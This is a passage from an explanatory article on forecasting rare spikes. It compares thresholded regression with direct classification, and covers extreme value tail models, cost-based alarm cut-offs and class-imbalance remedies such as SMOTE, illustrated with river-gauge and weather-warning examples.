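| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.31% | 97 |
| 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.095% | 960,000 |

The bell curve looks almost right when checked at two standard deviations, but at four it gives about a hundredth of the true chance of a spike. Over a million hours, the forecaster would expect 32 spikes and get about 3,100. Counting labels requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. After about 330 independent cases, enough to expect one spike, the count's typical error is already as small as the bell curve's.

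The harm depends on how far the event threshold is from that day's forecast. If a storm has raised the expected wave height to within two standard deviations of the threshold, the two curves give roughly similar answers. On quiet days, the bell curve makes the danger look close to zero. This underestimate may not matter to an operator who acts only when the probability reaches 10%, but it matters a great deal to an insurer adding up small risks over thousands of days.

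For their rainfall forecasts, Baggio and Muzy tried three skewed distributions for the amount of rain (the lognormal, the inverse Gaussian and the Weibull). All three gave similar Brier and Peirce skill scores, though the Weibull was slightly worse. The choice mattered little among these plausible distributions, but Baggio and Muzy warn that an unsuitable one could remove the advantage over direct classification.

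Extreme value theory offers a way to model the tail without assuming a shape for the whole distribution. The usual method, peaks over threshold, starts by choosing a level u that is high but below the event threshold c. It then splits the chance of a spike into two factors:

P(Y > c) = P(Y > u) × (1 + γ(c − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

*Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation* (2025) estimates the first factor by counting how often the outcome exceeds u. It computes the second factor, the chance that an outcome already above u also exceeds c, from a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape γ. The tail is heavy when γ is positive and falls off exponentially when γ is zero. When γ is negative, the outcome has a maximum. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies using this distribution by showing that, for a wide class of outcomes, the amounts by which they exceed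 u come close to following it once u is high enough, whatever the outcome's distribution looks like below u.

In the Student t example, if u is two standard deviations above the mean, 2.03% of outcomes exceed it. In theory, γ is 1/3 for this tail, and matching the average excess gives a σ of 0.76 standard deviations. The second factor for a threshold of four standard deviations is 15.2%, so the estimated chance of a spike is 0.31%, which is correct.

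The drawback is that only the observations above u help to estimate the tail. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) says that using about the top 1% is often reasonable, which would leave 88 observations from a year of hourly records. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) found that finite samples make the peaks-over-threshold method less reliable.

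In a sample of 10,000 independent cases from the Student t example, about 200 exceed u and about 31 are spikes. Someone who knew the exact family and had to estimate only its centre and spread could estimate the chance of a spike with a standard error of about 3% of its value. The standard error is about 15% with the tail model and 18% with a simple count of the spikes. The tail model therefore avoids the bell curve's hundredfold error but loses most of the saving in data that made the indirect route attractive. It is more useful when c is higher than any value on record, because counting then gives an estimate of zero.

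Forecasters can also let both factors depend on the predictors. Estimating the first factor, P(Y > u | X), is then direct classification of a milder, more common event.

### When spikes have a cause of their own

For example, a river gauge might sit downstream of a reservoir. Ordinary river levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a spike is a reading more than 40 centimetres above the usual level. The reservoir is full in 10% of readings. A full reservoir does not affect the river level unless the operators open the gates, as they have in 2% of the full-reservoir readings. The river then stands 60 centimetres above its usual level.

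A record of 10,000 readings would contain about 1,000 taken when the reservoir was full, and 20 of those would be spikes. The other 9,000 would contain 0.3 spikes on average. A classifier that has the state of the reservoir as a predictor can easily learn this difference, and estimates the chance of a spike at about 2% when the reservoir is full and close to zero otherwise.

A full reservoir adds a 2% chance that the river rises by 60 centimetres. A regression on the river level correctly finds that this raises the average by 1.2 centimetres, but that average doesn't show the risk of a large rise. The table shows the probabilities that result from assuming a bell curve around the predicted mean.

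| Forecast | Reservoir full | Reservoir not full |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a spike | 2.0% | 0.003% |
| Predicted mean, same spread on all days | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| Predicted mean and spread | 0.14% | 0.003% |

With one spread for all days, the forecast risk when the reservoir is full is more than 200 times too low. Letting the spread vary helps, because occasional jumps to 60 centimetres make levels more variable when the reservoir is full. The forecast then identifies the dangerous days, but the risk it gives for them is still 14 times too low.

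The ranking can also be wrong when there are other predictors. Suppose rain raises the expected level by 5 centimetres and leaves the spread unchanged. The regression with a constant spread ranks a rainy day with a half-empty reservoir above a dry day with a full one, although the true chance of a spike is 0.02% on the rainy day and 2% on the dry one.

Giving hard cases more weight does not solve this problem. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) simulated a regression in which one input had an extra effect in the top 5% of its range. Training that concentrated on the cases with the largest errors improved the fit for badly predicted cases but slightly worsened the average fit. The rare cases in that simulation had a different mean, whereas the river gauge regression already gets the mean right but faces a distribution of levels that has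 two peaks when the reservoir is full.

The usual remedy is a two-part model. One part estimates the probability π(X) that the special process is operating (here, that the operators have opened the gates), and the other estimates how large the outcome will be in each case:

P(Y > c | X) = π(X) × P(Y > c | special, X) + (1 − π(X)) × P(Y > c | ordinary, X).

Most hours are dry, so no single smooth curve fits hourly rainfall. Baggio and Muzy's network therefore outputs the probability of any rain and a distribution for the amount if it rains.

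How much data this saves depends on how common the special process is. Rain fell in about 8% of the hours in Baggio and Muzy's records, so a threshold exceeded 0.4% of the time gives 20 wet hours for every spike. The first part of their model has many more positive examples to train on than a classifier for heavy rain. On the river, however, every gate opening is a spike, so the first part of the model has the same 20 positive examples as a direct classifier and estimates the 2% with the same standard error, 0.44 percentage points. The second part is useful for predicting damage or applying a different threshold, but it adds almost nothing to a forecast of whether the river will rise by 40 centimetres.

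A two-part model also requires the forecaster to know which process produced each observation. In this example, the forecaster could get this from the dam's logs. Without them, the forecaster would have to infer the process from the river levels, which is easy when gate openings raise the river by 60 centimetres and much harder when they raise it by 20.

The peaks-over-threshold method is itself a two-part model when applied to events over time. *Impact of Global Warming on Extreme Rainfall in Taiwan* (2025) describes the standard version, in which exceedances occur at random at some average rate and their sizes are independent of their timing and of one another. Storms tend to produce exceedances in clusters, which breaks these assumptions. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) relaxes the assumptions about both timing and size.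 In its model, one exceedance makes others more likely for a while, and sizes can vary between clusters. This is more realistic but requires estimating more quantities from the same exceedances.

### When there is nothing to regress on

Some events, such as a coup or a patient's death, are not defined by a measured number crossing a threshold. Regression has no continuous outcome to forecast in these cases, so direct classification is the only one of the two methods available.

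Logistic regression is mathematically equivalent to a model in which the event occurs when a hidden quantity with logistic errors passes some limit. If the event is death from an illness, the hidden quantity could be the severity of the illness. But nobody has measured this quantity, so there are no recorded near-misses to learn from, and describing the model this way adds no information.

Forecasters can sometimes use milder events or related measurements as substitutes for the rare event. Faletto and Bien, for example, use clicks to help predict purchases, and a hospital might forecast blood pressure or oxygen levels instead of deaths. A substitute works better the more closely it is tied to the event. Even a perfect forecast of oxygen levels would miss deaths from causes that leave oxygen normal until just before death.

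Extreme value theory can still help when the predictors take extreme values. *Binary Outcome Models with Extreme Covariates* (2025) considers a yes/no outcome and a heavy-tailed predictor. Suppose the share of cases with a predictor above x falls in proportion to 1/x² among events and 1/x³ among non-events. Very large values are then relatively more common among events, and at large enough values of x, the odds of an event rise in proportion to x. This relationship gives a classifier a basis for extrapolating to predictor values larger than any in its training data, but there must be enough events to estimate how quickly the tail falls among them.

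### Many thresholds at once

A compromise between the two routes is to train classifiers for several thresholds on the same data. The one for 10 centimetres has many positive examples and the one for 40 has few, but together they estimate the distribution of river levels without assuming its shape. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (2024) uses such a method, called distribution regression. For each level y, it models the probability that the outcome is at most y as Λ(Xβ(y)), where Λ is the normal or logistic cumulative distribution function. The weights β(y) can vary with y, so a predictor can have no effect on ordinary values and a large effect on spikes.

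The river example shows how much this freedom can matter. The table gives the chance of exceeding each of four levels and the odds ratio between readings with and without a full reservoir. For comparison, the last column gives the odds ratios if a full reservoir simply raised every reading by 1.2 centimetres.

| Height above the usual level | Not full | Full | Odds ratio | Odds ratio for a uniform rise |
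|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 15.9% | 17.5% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 cm | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 cm | 0.13% | 2.1% | 16 | 1.5 |
| 40 cm | 0.003% | 2.0% | 645 | 1.6 |

A model with the same weights at every threshold cannot reproduce the fourth column. A model with separate weights can, but if those weights are unrelated, the classifier for the rare 40-centimetre threshold learns only from the 40-centimetre labels and is as short of data as any other direct classifier. The calculation that labels at three thresholds keep 76% of the information about the mean no longer applies, because it assumed that a change in the mean moves the whole curve. About three records out of four would contain no 40-centimetre spikes that occurred without a full reservoir, and plain logistic regression would then put the probability of such a spike at practically zero.

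In practice, forecasters choose something in between. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* restricts the weights far out in the tail, where data are sparse, by assuming they can be extrapolated from less extreme levels. Faletto and Bien's PRESTO is another compromise. A neural network can also share its hidden layers among all thresholds and give each threshold its own output. All three need less data because they assume that lower levels are informative about higher ones, but this assumption fails for the river between 20 and 40 centimetres.

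### Large ordinary values or a different kind of event

The choice between thresholding a regression and classifying directly therefore depends heavily on how spikes arise. If they are large values of the ordinary process, a regression can learn about them from quiet days. If they are events of another kind, quiet days are little help in predicting when they will happen, and the forecaster has to learn from the spikes themselves, using a classifier or the occurrence part of a two-part model. Heavy tails are an intermediate case, in which ordinary days still help to estimate where the distribution is centred but are much less useful for estimating its extremes.

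A simple check is to count near-misses, which are levels within half a standard deviation below the threshold. If river levels followed a single bell curve and 0.2% of them were spikes, 10,000 readings would include 20 spikes and 67 near-misses. The river in the example would have about 2 near-misses for the same 20 spikes. So few near-misses rule out the bell curve but do not prove that the spikes have a separate cause, because a heavy tail also makes near-misses scarcer. The Student t example has about 10 for every 20 spikes.

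Comparing a predictor's effect at several thresholds gives better evidence. An odds ratio that rises from 1.1 to 645 indicates that something new happens at high levels. One can also remove the spikes from the training data, fit a regression to the rest, and test whether it still ranks the spike days above the quiet ones. If the spikes are just large values from the same process as the rest, the ranking should remain fairly good. In the river example, the regression would learn nothing about the reservoir and would rank the gate openings no better than chance.

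In Baggio and Muzy's simulation, where the only predictable change was a shift of the ordinary distribution, the Peirce score of the distributional forecast rose as spikes became rarer. In their weather records, it also rose for wind but stayed roughly level for rain. They suggest that their predictors distinguish wet from dry hours better than extreme from moderate rain.

Forecasters can also check the fitted tail directly. If a model is correct, outcomes should exceed its predicted 99th percentile 1% of the time. This is a fairer test than looking at the largest outcomes, because a 5-metre wave in a winter storm may be less surprising than a 3-metre wave in a summer calm. But forecasters have to test different conditions separately. Suppose a model gives every river reading a 0.2% chance of being a spike. Over 10,000 readings it predicts 20 spikes, and 20 occur, so the model appears correct.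 But all 20 occur among the 1,000 readings taken with a full reservoir, where the model predicts only 2. It predicts the other 18 among the remaining 9,000 readings, where none occur.

Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026), in *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, designed plots for checking a model's fit in separate regions of the predictors. For each observation, they calculate the model's probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every region as well as overall. The plots show many regions on a common scale, with margins for chance variation that hardly depend on how many observations a region contains. Mackay and colleagues also point out that the model with the best likelihood may still fit badly, because likelihood shows only that it fits better than the other candidates.

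All these checks work better with more spikes, and a forecaster may have only two or three. Suppose the reservoir is full 10% of the time and was full during all three spikes. The probability of that happening by chance is one in a thousand, which is convincing if someone suspected the reservoir beforehand. But if the forecaster searched through 49 unrelated predictors, each present 10% of the time, there would be a 5% chance that at least one matched all three spikes by luck. With two spikes, the chance would be 39%, and the forecaster would probably learn more by asking the dam's operators what happened on those two days.

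## How unequal costs decide when to raise an alarm

The best cut-off for raising an alarm depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed spike, whether the probability of a spike comes from a regression or a classifier. A harbour that closes for a storm that never arrives loses a day's trade, but one that stays open when a storm hits may lose ships.

### The cost rule

Let P be the probability of a spike on a particular occasion. A false alarm costs C_false, a miss costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm is a mistake only if no spike follows, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_false. The expected cost of staying quiet is P × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

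P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the best alarm cut-off, p*, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if the two mistakes cost the same, 10% if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and 1% if a miss costs 99 times as much. The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated P already reflects it.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) also allows correct decisions to have costs. C_false is then the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of correctly staying quiet, and C_miss is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct alarm.

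Meteorologists reach the same rule through the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Suppose a harbour master can close the harbour at a cost C, or leave it open and lose L if the waves come. Closing always costs C, and staying open costs P × L on average, so closing is cheaper when P > C/L. With C = $10,000 and L = $100,000, the cut-off is 10%. This is the nine-to-one case again, because a false alarm wastes $10,000 and a miss costs $90,000 more than closing would have.

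The cost of a miss is $90,000, which is the $100,000 loss minus the $10,000 that closing the harbour would have cost. Counting the full $100,000 lowers the cut-off only slightly, from 10% to 9.1%, but if closing cost $50,000, the same mistake would lower it from 50% to 33%. Protection is also rarely complete, so the national weather service MeteoSwiss includes the cost that remains after protective action in its economic profile of each customer. If closing the harbour prevents only half of the $100,000 loss, spending $10,000 saves $50,000, and the cut-off rises to 20%.

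### One forecast at five cut-offs

Suppose the outcome follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the event threshold is its 99th percentile, 2.33. The predictors account for half the variance. The forecaster always knows m, the expected outcome given the predictors, exactly, and the remaining error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71. This is Baggio and Muzy's model with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, except that the forecaster doesn't have to estimate anything from data.

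The table covers 100,000 occasions, of which 1,000 are spikes. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9.

| Alarm cut-off | Alarm if m exceeds | Alarms | Spikes caught | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | – | 0 | 0 | undefined | 9,000 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 8,750 |
| 20% | 1.73 | 718 | 222 | 31% | 7,500 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 2,231 | 431 | 19% | 6,920 |
| 5% | 1.16 | 4,997 | 625 | 13% | 7,750 |
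| 1% | 0.68 | 16,762 | 894 | 5% | 16,820 |

Raising an alarm only when m reaches the event threshold produces alarms on 0.05% of occasions and catches 3% of the spikes. This barely lowers the cost compared with having no forecast. Although m forecasts the mean perfectly, expected values vary less than outcomes because they leave out the noise. The outcome reaches the threshold of 2.33 on 1% of occasions, but m has a standard deviation of only 0.71, so it would have to be 3.3 standard deviations above its average to reach 2.33.

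With a cut-off of 10%, the forecaster raises an alarm when m exceeds 2.33 − 1.28 × 0.71 = 1.42, since 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The forecaster now raises an alarm on 2.2% of occasions and catches 43% of the spikes. The total cost falls by 21%, from 8,750 to 6,920.

Four in five of these alarms are false, but with these costs an alarm is worth raising whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. The precision of 19% is an average over all the alarms, most of which have a chance well above 10%. Lowering the threshold to 5% would add 2,766 alarms and catch another 194 spikes, about one for every 14 added alarms. This would reduce the cost of misses by about 1,750 but increase the cost of false alarms by about 2,570.

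A classifier can under-warn in the same way. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, warns that the library's default cut-off of 50% is probably not the best one for a given task. With perfect probabilities, a classifier left at that default would raise the same 50 alarms as the thresholded mean. Unequal costs are therefore a reason to want a probability from either a classifier or a distributional forecast, but not a reason to prefer the classifier.

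Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example from Tropical Cyclone Jasper. Early on 17 December 2023, a single high-resolution forecast predicted 57 mm of rain for the day at Cairns in Queensland. Their lowest warning category began at 298 mm, so that forecast alone gave no reason to warn. But 6 of the 51 members of an ensemble from the same forecasting centre exceeded 415 mm, the threshold for extreme rain. That 12% chance was enough for an Orange Warning, the second-highest level, and 370 mm fell. We can't tell from one storm how often this happens. The single forecast was one model run rather than an expected value, but like a thresholded mean, it implied a chance of heavy rain of either 0% or 100%.

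### What a forecast is worth to different users

Forecasters often convert such costs into relative economic value, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses for extreme weather. This value is the amount a forecast saves compared with the best decision made without one, divided by the amount a perfect forecast would save. In the example, the best decision without a forecast is never to raise an alarm. The thresholded mean has a value of 0.03, and the 10% cut-off has 0.23.

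A forecast's value depends on the user's costs. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an ensemble with a model that gives every user the same yes/no forecast. For unusually warm conditions one day ahead, the yes/no forecast had value only for users with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves, but users with very low ratios gain most from an ensemble because they can act on a small probability.

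The Peirce skill score assumes particular costs. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, explains that relative economic value is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it equals the Peirce score (under another name). For a 1% event, those are users to whom a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. A forecaster aiming for the best Peirce score would use the 1% cut-off in the table. If a miss costs only nine times as much as a false alarm, using that cut-off is nearly twice as expensive as never raising an alarm. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, object to the Peirce score and related scores for this reason, warning that forecasters who tried to maximise them could issue a very large number of false alarms.

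### Thresholding a quantile

The forecaster can also apply the cost rule without calculating a probability. The outcome has more than a 10% chance of exceeding c exactly when the 90% quantile of the forecast distribution, the value the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, is above c. In general, the forecaster should raise an alarm when the 1 − p* quantile exceeds the event threshold. In the example, the 90% quantile is m + 0.91, which exceeds 2.33 when m exceeds 1.42, as before. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the rule to rain. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should act if the 90% quantile of the rainfall forecast is above zero.

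The costs therefore determine which quantile to forecast. A regression model can be trained to predict the 90% quantile by penalizing each unit of underprediction nine times as heavily as each unit of overprediction. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that this training objective adds up the costs of misses and false alarms over every event threshold, with equal weight. The model therefore works for any threshold but only one cost ratio, whereas a classifier's probability works for any cost ratio but only one threshold. Because all thresholds count equally, training may also favor accuracy at ordinary levels over accuracy at the rare level that matters.

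With symmetrical errors the expected value is the median, but with skewed errors it can be almost any quantile. Taggart and colleagues describe a day with a 30% chance of rain, averaging 20 mm if any falls. The expected rainfall is 6 mm, and if the amounts follow an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding 6 mm is 22%. If another day has a 10% chance of rain averaging 60 mm, the expected rainfall is again 6 mm, but the chance of exceeding it is 9%. Someone who compares the expected rainfall with a threshold of 6 mm is therefore using a probability cut-off of 22% on the first day and 9% on the second, without having chosen either.

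The mean is exactly the right number to compare with the threshold when a miss costs a dollar for every millimetre by which the rain exceeds the threshold, and a false alarm costs a dollar for every millimetre by which it falls short. The expected saving from an alarm is then the expected rainfall minus the threshold, so an alarm is worth raising whenever the mean is above the threshold. If a miss costs nine dollars per millimetre and a false alarm still costs one, the right number to compare lies above the mean and is called an expectile. In the standard example, these charges would put the line for m at 1.72, between the 2.33 for equal charges and the 1.42 for fixed costs. Charging by the millimetre is more realistic than a fixed cost per miss when damage grows steadily with the size of the event, but less realistic for a sea wall that either holds or fails.

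### When lowering the line is enough

In the example, someone with only the point forecast can fully correct the alarm rule by lowering its threshold from 2.33 to 1.42. They don't need to know the shape of the errors, because they can try various thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works because the errors have the same distribution on every occasion, so a higher forecast m always means a higher chance of a spike.

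Using a single alarm line for m fails when the spread of the errors changes. Suppose m and the event threshold stay the same, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 on half the occasions (settled) and 0.92 on the other half (unsettled). The average variance of the errors is unchanged, and spikes now happen on 1.2% of occasions. If the alarm should be raised when the probability of a spike reaches 10%, the line for m should be 1.81 on settled occasions and 1.15 on unsettled ones.

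The best single line is 1.49. When m is at that line on a settled occasion, the chance of a spike is under 2%, too low to justify an alarm. On an unsettled occasion it is 18%, so the alarm should go off at a much lower m. Compared with never raising an alarm, the single line saves about 1,530 per 100,000 occasions and the separate lines save about 2,420. The single line therefore loses over a third of the possible saving, and adjusting it can't recover that loss because the point forecast lacks the necessary information. A distributional forecast that includes the spread can recover it, as can a classifier whose predictors show which occasions are unsettled. At the river gauge below the reservoir, lowering the line would help even less, since a full reservoir hardly changes the expected level.

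The cost rule also needs the forecast probabilities to be right, at least near the cut-off. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that a model can support the best decisions while being badly calibrated everywhere else. If the cut-off is 10%, a patient with a true risk of 60% gets the same decision whether the forecast is 40% or 90%.

Moving the cut-off can compensate for probabilities that are wrong near it. Taggart and colleagues tested this on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, assuming that a miss cost three times as much as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the correct cut-off for calibrated forecasts is 25%. An automated system had the lowest cost when it warned at a stated probability of 16%, because it tended to forecast too little heavy rain. The official forecasts, which meteorologists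 edited by hand, tended to forecast too much and did best at 34%. Using these cut-offs instead of 25% reduced costs by 3% and 7% respectively. These reductions are probably somewhat overstated, because the cut-offs were chosen and tested on the same data.

### Who should choose the cut-off

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, argued in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that forecasters should supply probabilities and leave decisions to the people who bear the costs. A yes/no forecast assumes a ratio between the cost of a missed event and the cost of a false alarm, and everyone who uses the forecast has to accept that ratio. He wanted to decide for himself whether a chance of rain justified carrying an umbrella. A probability also allows choices other than yes and no. A doctor who sees a 40% chance of disease can order another test, or start treatment at a low dose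 and change it later.

Harrell objects to yes/no answers, not to models trained on yes/no labels. He regards logistic regression as estimating probabilities and complains when people call it a classifier. A distributional forecast meets his demand for a probability, and so does direct classification if it outputs one, but a thresholded point forecast gives only a yes or no.

One reply is that many decisions are made without a person present. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* gives the example of card payments, which a system must accept or refuse before anyone knows whether they are fraudulent. Cremer and Strbac's *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) considers electricity grids, where simulating whether the grid would survive a fault can take too long for real-time use. Other users have only two options anyway.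 *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) mentions the organisers of an outdoor event, who can either cancel it when strong gusts are possible or ignore the danger. If their costs stay the same, they can fix a cut-off once and treat every later forecast as a yes or no.

With automation, someone has to choose the cut-off in advance, but they can do so outside the forecasting model. Cremer and Strbac first calibrate the classifier's probabilities, then choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan recommends the same approach over reweighting the training data by cost.

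Elkan's card example shows why the separation is useful. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 40%, a $100 payment above 15%, and a $1,000 payment above 4%. It could not apply these different thresholds to a model that returned only "fraud" or "not fraud".

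Harrell's argument is harder to apply to public warnings, because a siren sounds for everyone. Taggart and Wilke describe an imaginary town that sets its probability cut-offs by asking residents how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At a river height of 3 metres a causeway floods, and residents consider a miss as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is 50%. At 4 metres the primary school has to close, a miss is three times as bad, and the cut-off is 25%. At 6 metres floodwater isolates a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad, and the cut-off is 20%. Some residents will disagree with these ratios. The town can publish the probability with the warning, so that a family with a disabled relative can leave earlier than its neighbours.

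### Unknown and disputed costs

Few people can say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but a rough answer is often good enough. In the example, using a cut-off of 5% instead of 10% raises the total cost by 12%, and using 20% raises it by 8%. Similarly, in Taggart and Wilke's simulation of extreme heat warnings, forecasters who used noticeably higher or lower cut-offs than instructed scored 5 or 6% worse than one who followed the instructions with the same information. A forecaster who used the right cut-offs but knew only the season, not the current weather pattern, scored about three times worse.

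If the costs are uncertain, the forecaster should average the costs rather than the cut-offs. Suppose a miss is equally likely to cost 3 or 15 times as much as a false alarm. The average is 9, which gives a cut-off of 10%. Averaging the cut-offs of 25% and 6% would give about 16%, which is too high.

Averaging does not settle a dispute between people who would bear different costs, but showing them what each cut-off would achieve may help. In the example, moving from 20% to 10% catches 209 more spikes but raises 1,304 more false alarms, or about six for each extra spike. Moving from 10% to 5% raises about 13 more false alarms for each extra spike. A committee that cannot agree on the cost of a shipwreck may still agree on whether preventing one is worth six needless closures.

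Sometimes people won't assign costs to errors. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, note that doing so can be "difficult or immoral", for example in diagnosing severe disease. They describe one alternative, the Neyman-Pearson approach, which limits the rate of the more serious error and makes the other as rare as possible. The forecaster then has to set the cut-off from data. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 10% of spikes, they could use the lowest probability given to any of 29 spikes kept out of training. This cut-off would miss more than 10% only if all 29 ranked in the top 90% of spikes by forecast probability, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Many records of rare events contain fewer than 29 spikes.

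A limit on misses also implies a ratio of costs. In the example, catching about 90% of spikes requires a cut-off of about 1%, which makes sense only if a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the base rate as the default cut-off implies a ratio too. Feng and colleagues mention setting the cost of missing the rare class in proportion to its rarity, which leads to that cut-off. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) describes a related forecast, the most extreme event whose predicted risk is higher than usual. These defaults are useful for drawing attention to unusual conditions, but using them to decide on costly action assumes that a miss becomes ten times worse whenever the event becomes ten times rarer.

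A warning service may have been using a cost ratio for years without writing it down. Taggart and colleagues show that estimating this ratio by comparing the numbers of false alarms and misses can give a badly wrong answer. In the example, the thresholded mean produces 20 false alarms and 970 misses, which would imply that its users think a false alarm is 48 times worse than a miss. But its cut-off is 50%, which treats them as equally bad. Taggart and colleagues get a better estimate from a signal detection theory formula that uses the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. For the 10% cut-off in the example, the formula gives 8%, while comparing the counts gives 24%.

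### Costs that change

If the relative harm of false alarms and missed events changes, a forecaster who has a probability only has to move the cut-off. This harm often varies with lead time, because an early warning gives people longer to prepare, but withdrawing it later damages trust. Taggart and colleagues studied this trade-off for warnings of rain above 50 mm in New South Wales, assuming that withdrawing an early warning was 15 times as bad as not having issued one early. Warnings one day ahead had a cut-off of 25%. For warnings two days ahead, the best cut-offs were 35% for the automated system and 40% for the official forecasts.

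Too many false alarms may also make people ignore warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith added to the cost-loss model a compliance rate q, the chance that people act when warned. The expected cost of a warning is then qC + (1 − q)PL, compared with PL for no warning. The warning is better when qC < qPL, and q cancels, leaving P > C/L as before. The cut-off should therefore stay the same if a fixed share of people ignore every warning. It should rise only if false alarms reduce compliance with later warnings, because each false alarm then also has a cost on later days. The size of that cost is uncertain. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 study by LeClerc and Joslyn which suggests that false alarms reduce trust only moderately, and that adding a well-explained probability to the forecast has a larger effect, increasing trust.

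### When people can check only some of the alarms

Sometimes people can deal with only a limited number of alarms. Harrell describes a marketer who can afford to advertise to n people and picks the n most likely to buy. Inspectors who can check only 500 of the 100,000 occasions in the example can likewise pick the 500 with the highest probabilities, which catches about 175 spikes. The lowest probability among those 500 is 24%, so the limit in effect raises the cut-off from 10% to 24%.

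The gap between the two cut-offs shows the value of adding inspectors. The next occasion on the list has a 24% chance of being a spike. On average, checking it would save 0.24 × 9 = 2.16 in misses and cost 0.76 in false alarms, a net gain of 1.4 times the cost of a false alarm. Hiring someone to make the extra check is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

To choose the top 500 cases, the probabilities only need to be in the right order. A point forecast is good enough for this if the spread is constant, but if the spread varies, it can rank a case with a small spread above a more dangerous one with a large spread. Inspectors who check the five highest-ranked cases every day will waste effort in calm weeks and miss spikes when several occur close together. With a fixed cut-off, they check more cases on dangerous days, but someone has to be available to do the extra work.

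## What class imbalance does to training and to scores

A classifier for a 1% event may never predict the event at a cut-off of 50%. A common remedy for class imbalance is to rebalance the training data until events are as common as non-events. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy on logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. In their simulations of a 1% event, the typical model trained without rebalancing caught no events at a cut-off of 50%, mostly because the cut-off was badly chosen. Its probabilities were right on average, and it did catch events once they lowered the cut-off to 1%.

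### A small share and a small number

The number of events in a dataset matters more than their share. In one dataset in *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), 1.85% of 3.7 million blood-glucose readings from intensive care, or about 68,000, were dangerously low. A yeast dataset in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) has a similar share of events, 1.4%, but only 34 of them. A classifier can learn a detailed pattern from 68,000 events but very little from 34.

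Suppose we want to estimate how much a warning sign changes the odds of a spike, and the sign is present in half of the spikes and half of the quiet cases. The variance of the estimated log odds ratio is roughly the sum of 1/n over the four groups (spikes and quiet cases, with and without the sign), where n is the size of each group.

| Spikes | Quiet cases | Share of spikes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
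| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 500 | 17% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 39,600 | 1% | 0.10 |

With 100 spikes, the estimate is slightly more precise when spikes make up 1% of the cases than when they make up 50%, because there are more quiet cases to learn from. Beyond a few thousand quiet cases, adding more improves precision very little, and only more spikes would improve it much.

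### Weights, undersampling and SMOTE

Class weights multiply each spike's contribution to the training error by some number. If 100 of 10,000 training cases are spikes, a weight of 99 makes the spikes together count as much as the 9,900 quiet cases. Random oversampling has nearly the same effect, because it copies spikes until there are 9,900 of them.

Undersampling keeps all 100 spikes and a random 100 of the quiet cases, and throws away the other 9,800. In the table, this raises the standard error from 0.20 to 0.28. It can also make a model impossible to fit. In one of van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events for 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge. But undersampling saves computing time, and someone who needs that could keep five quiet cases per spike and lose little precision.

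SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, invents new spikes:

1. Pick a spike from the training data.
2. Find the five other spikes with the most similar predictors, and choose one of them at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Create a new case that lies a fraction λ of the way from the first spike to the second, and label it a spike.

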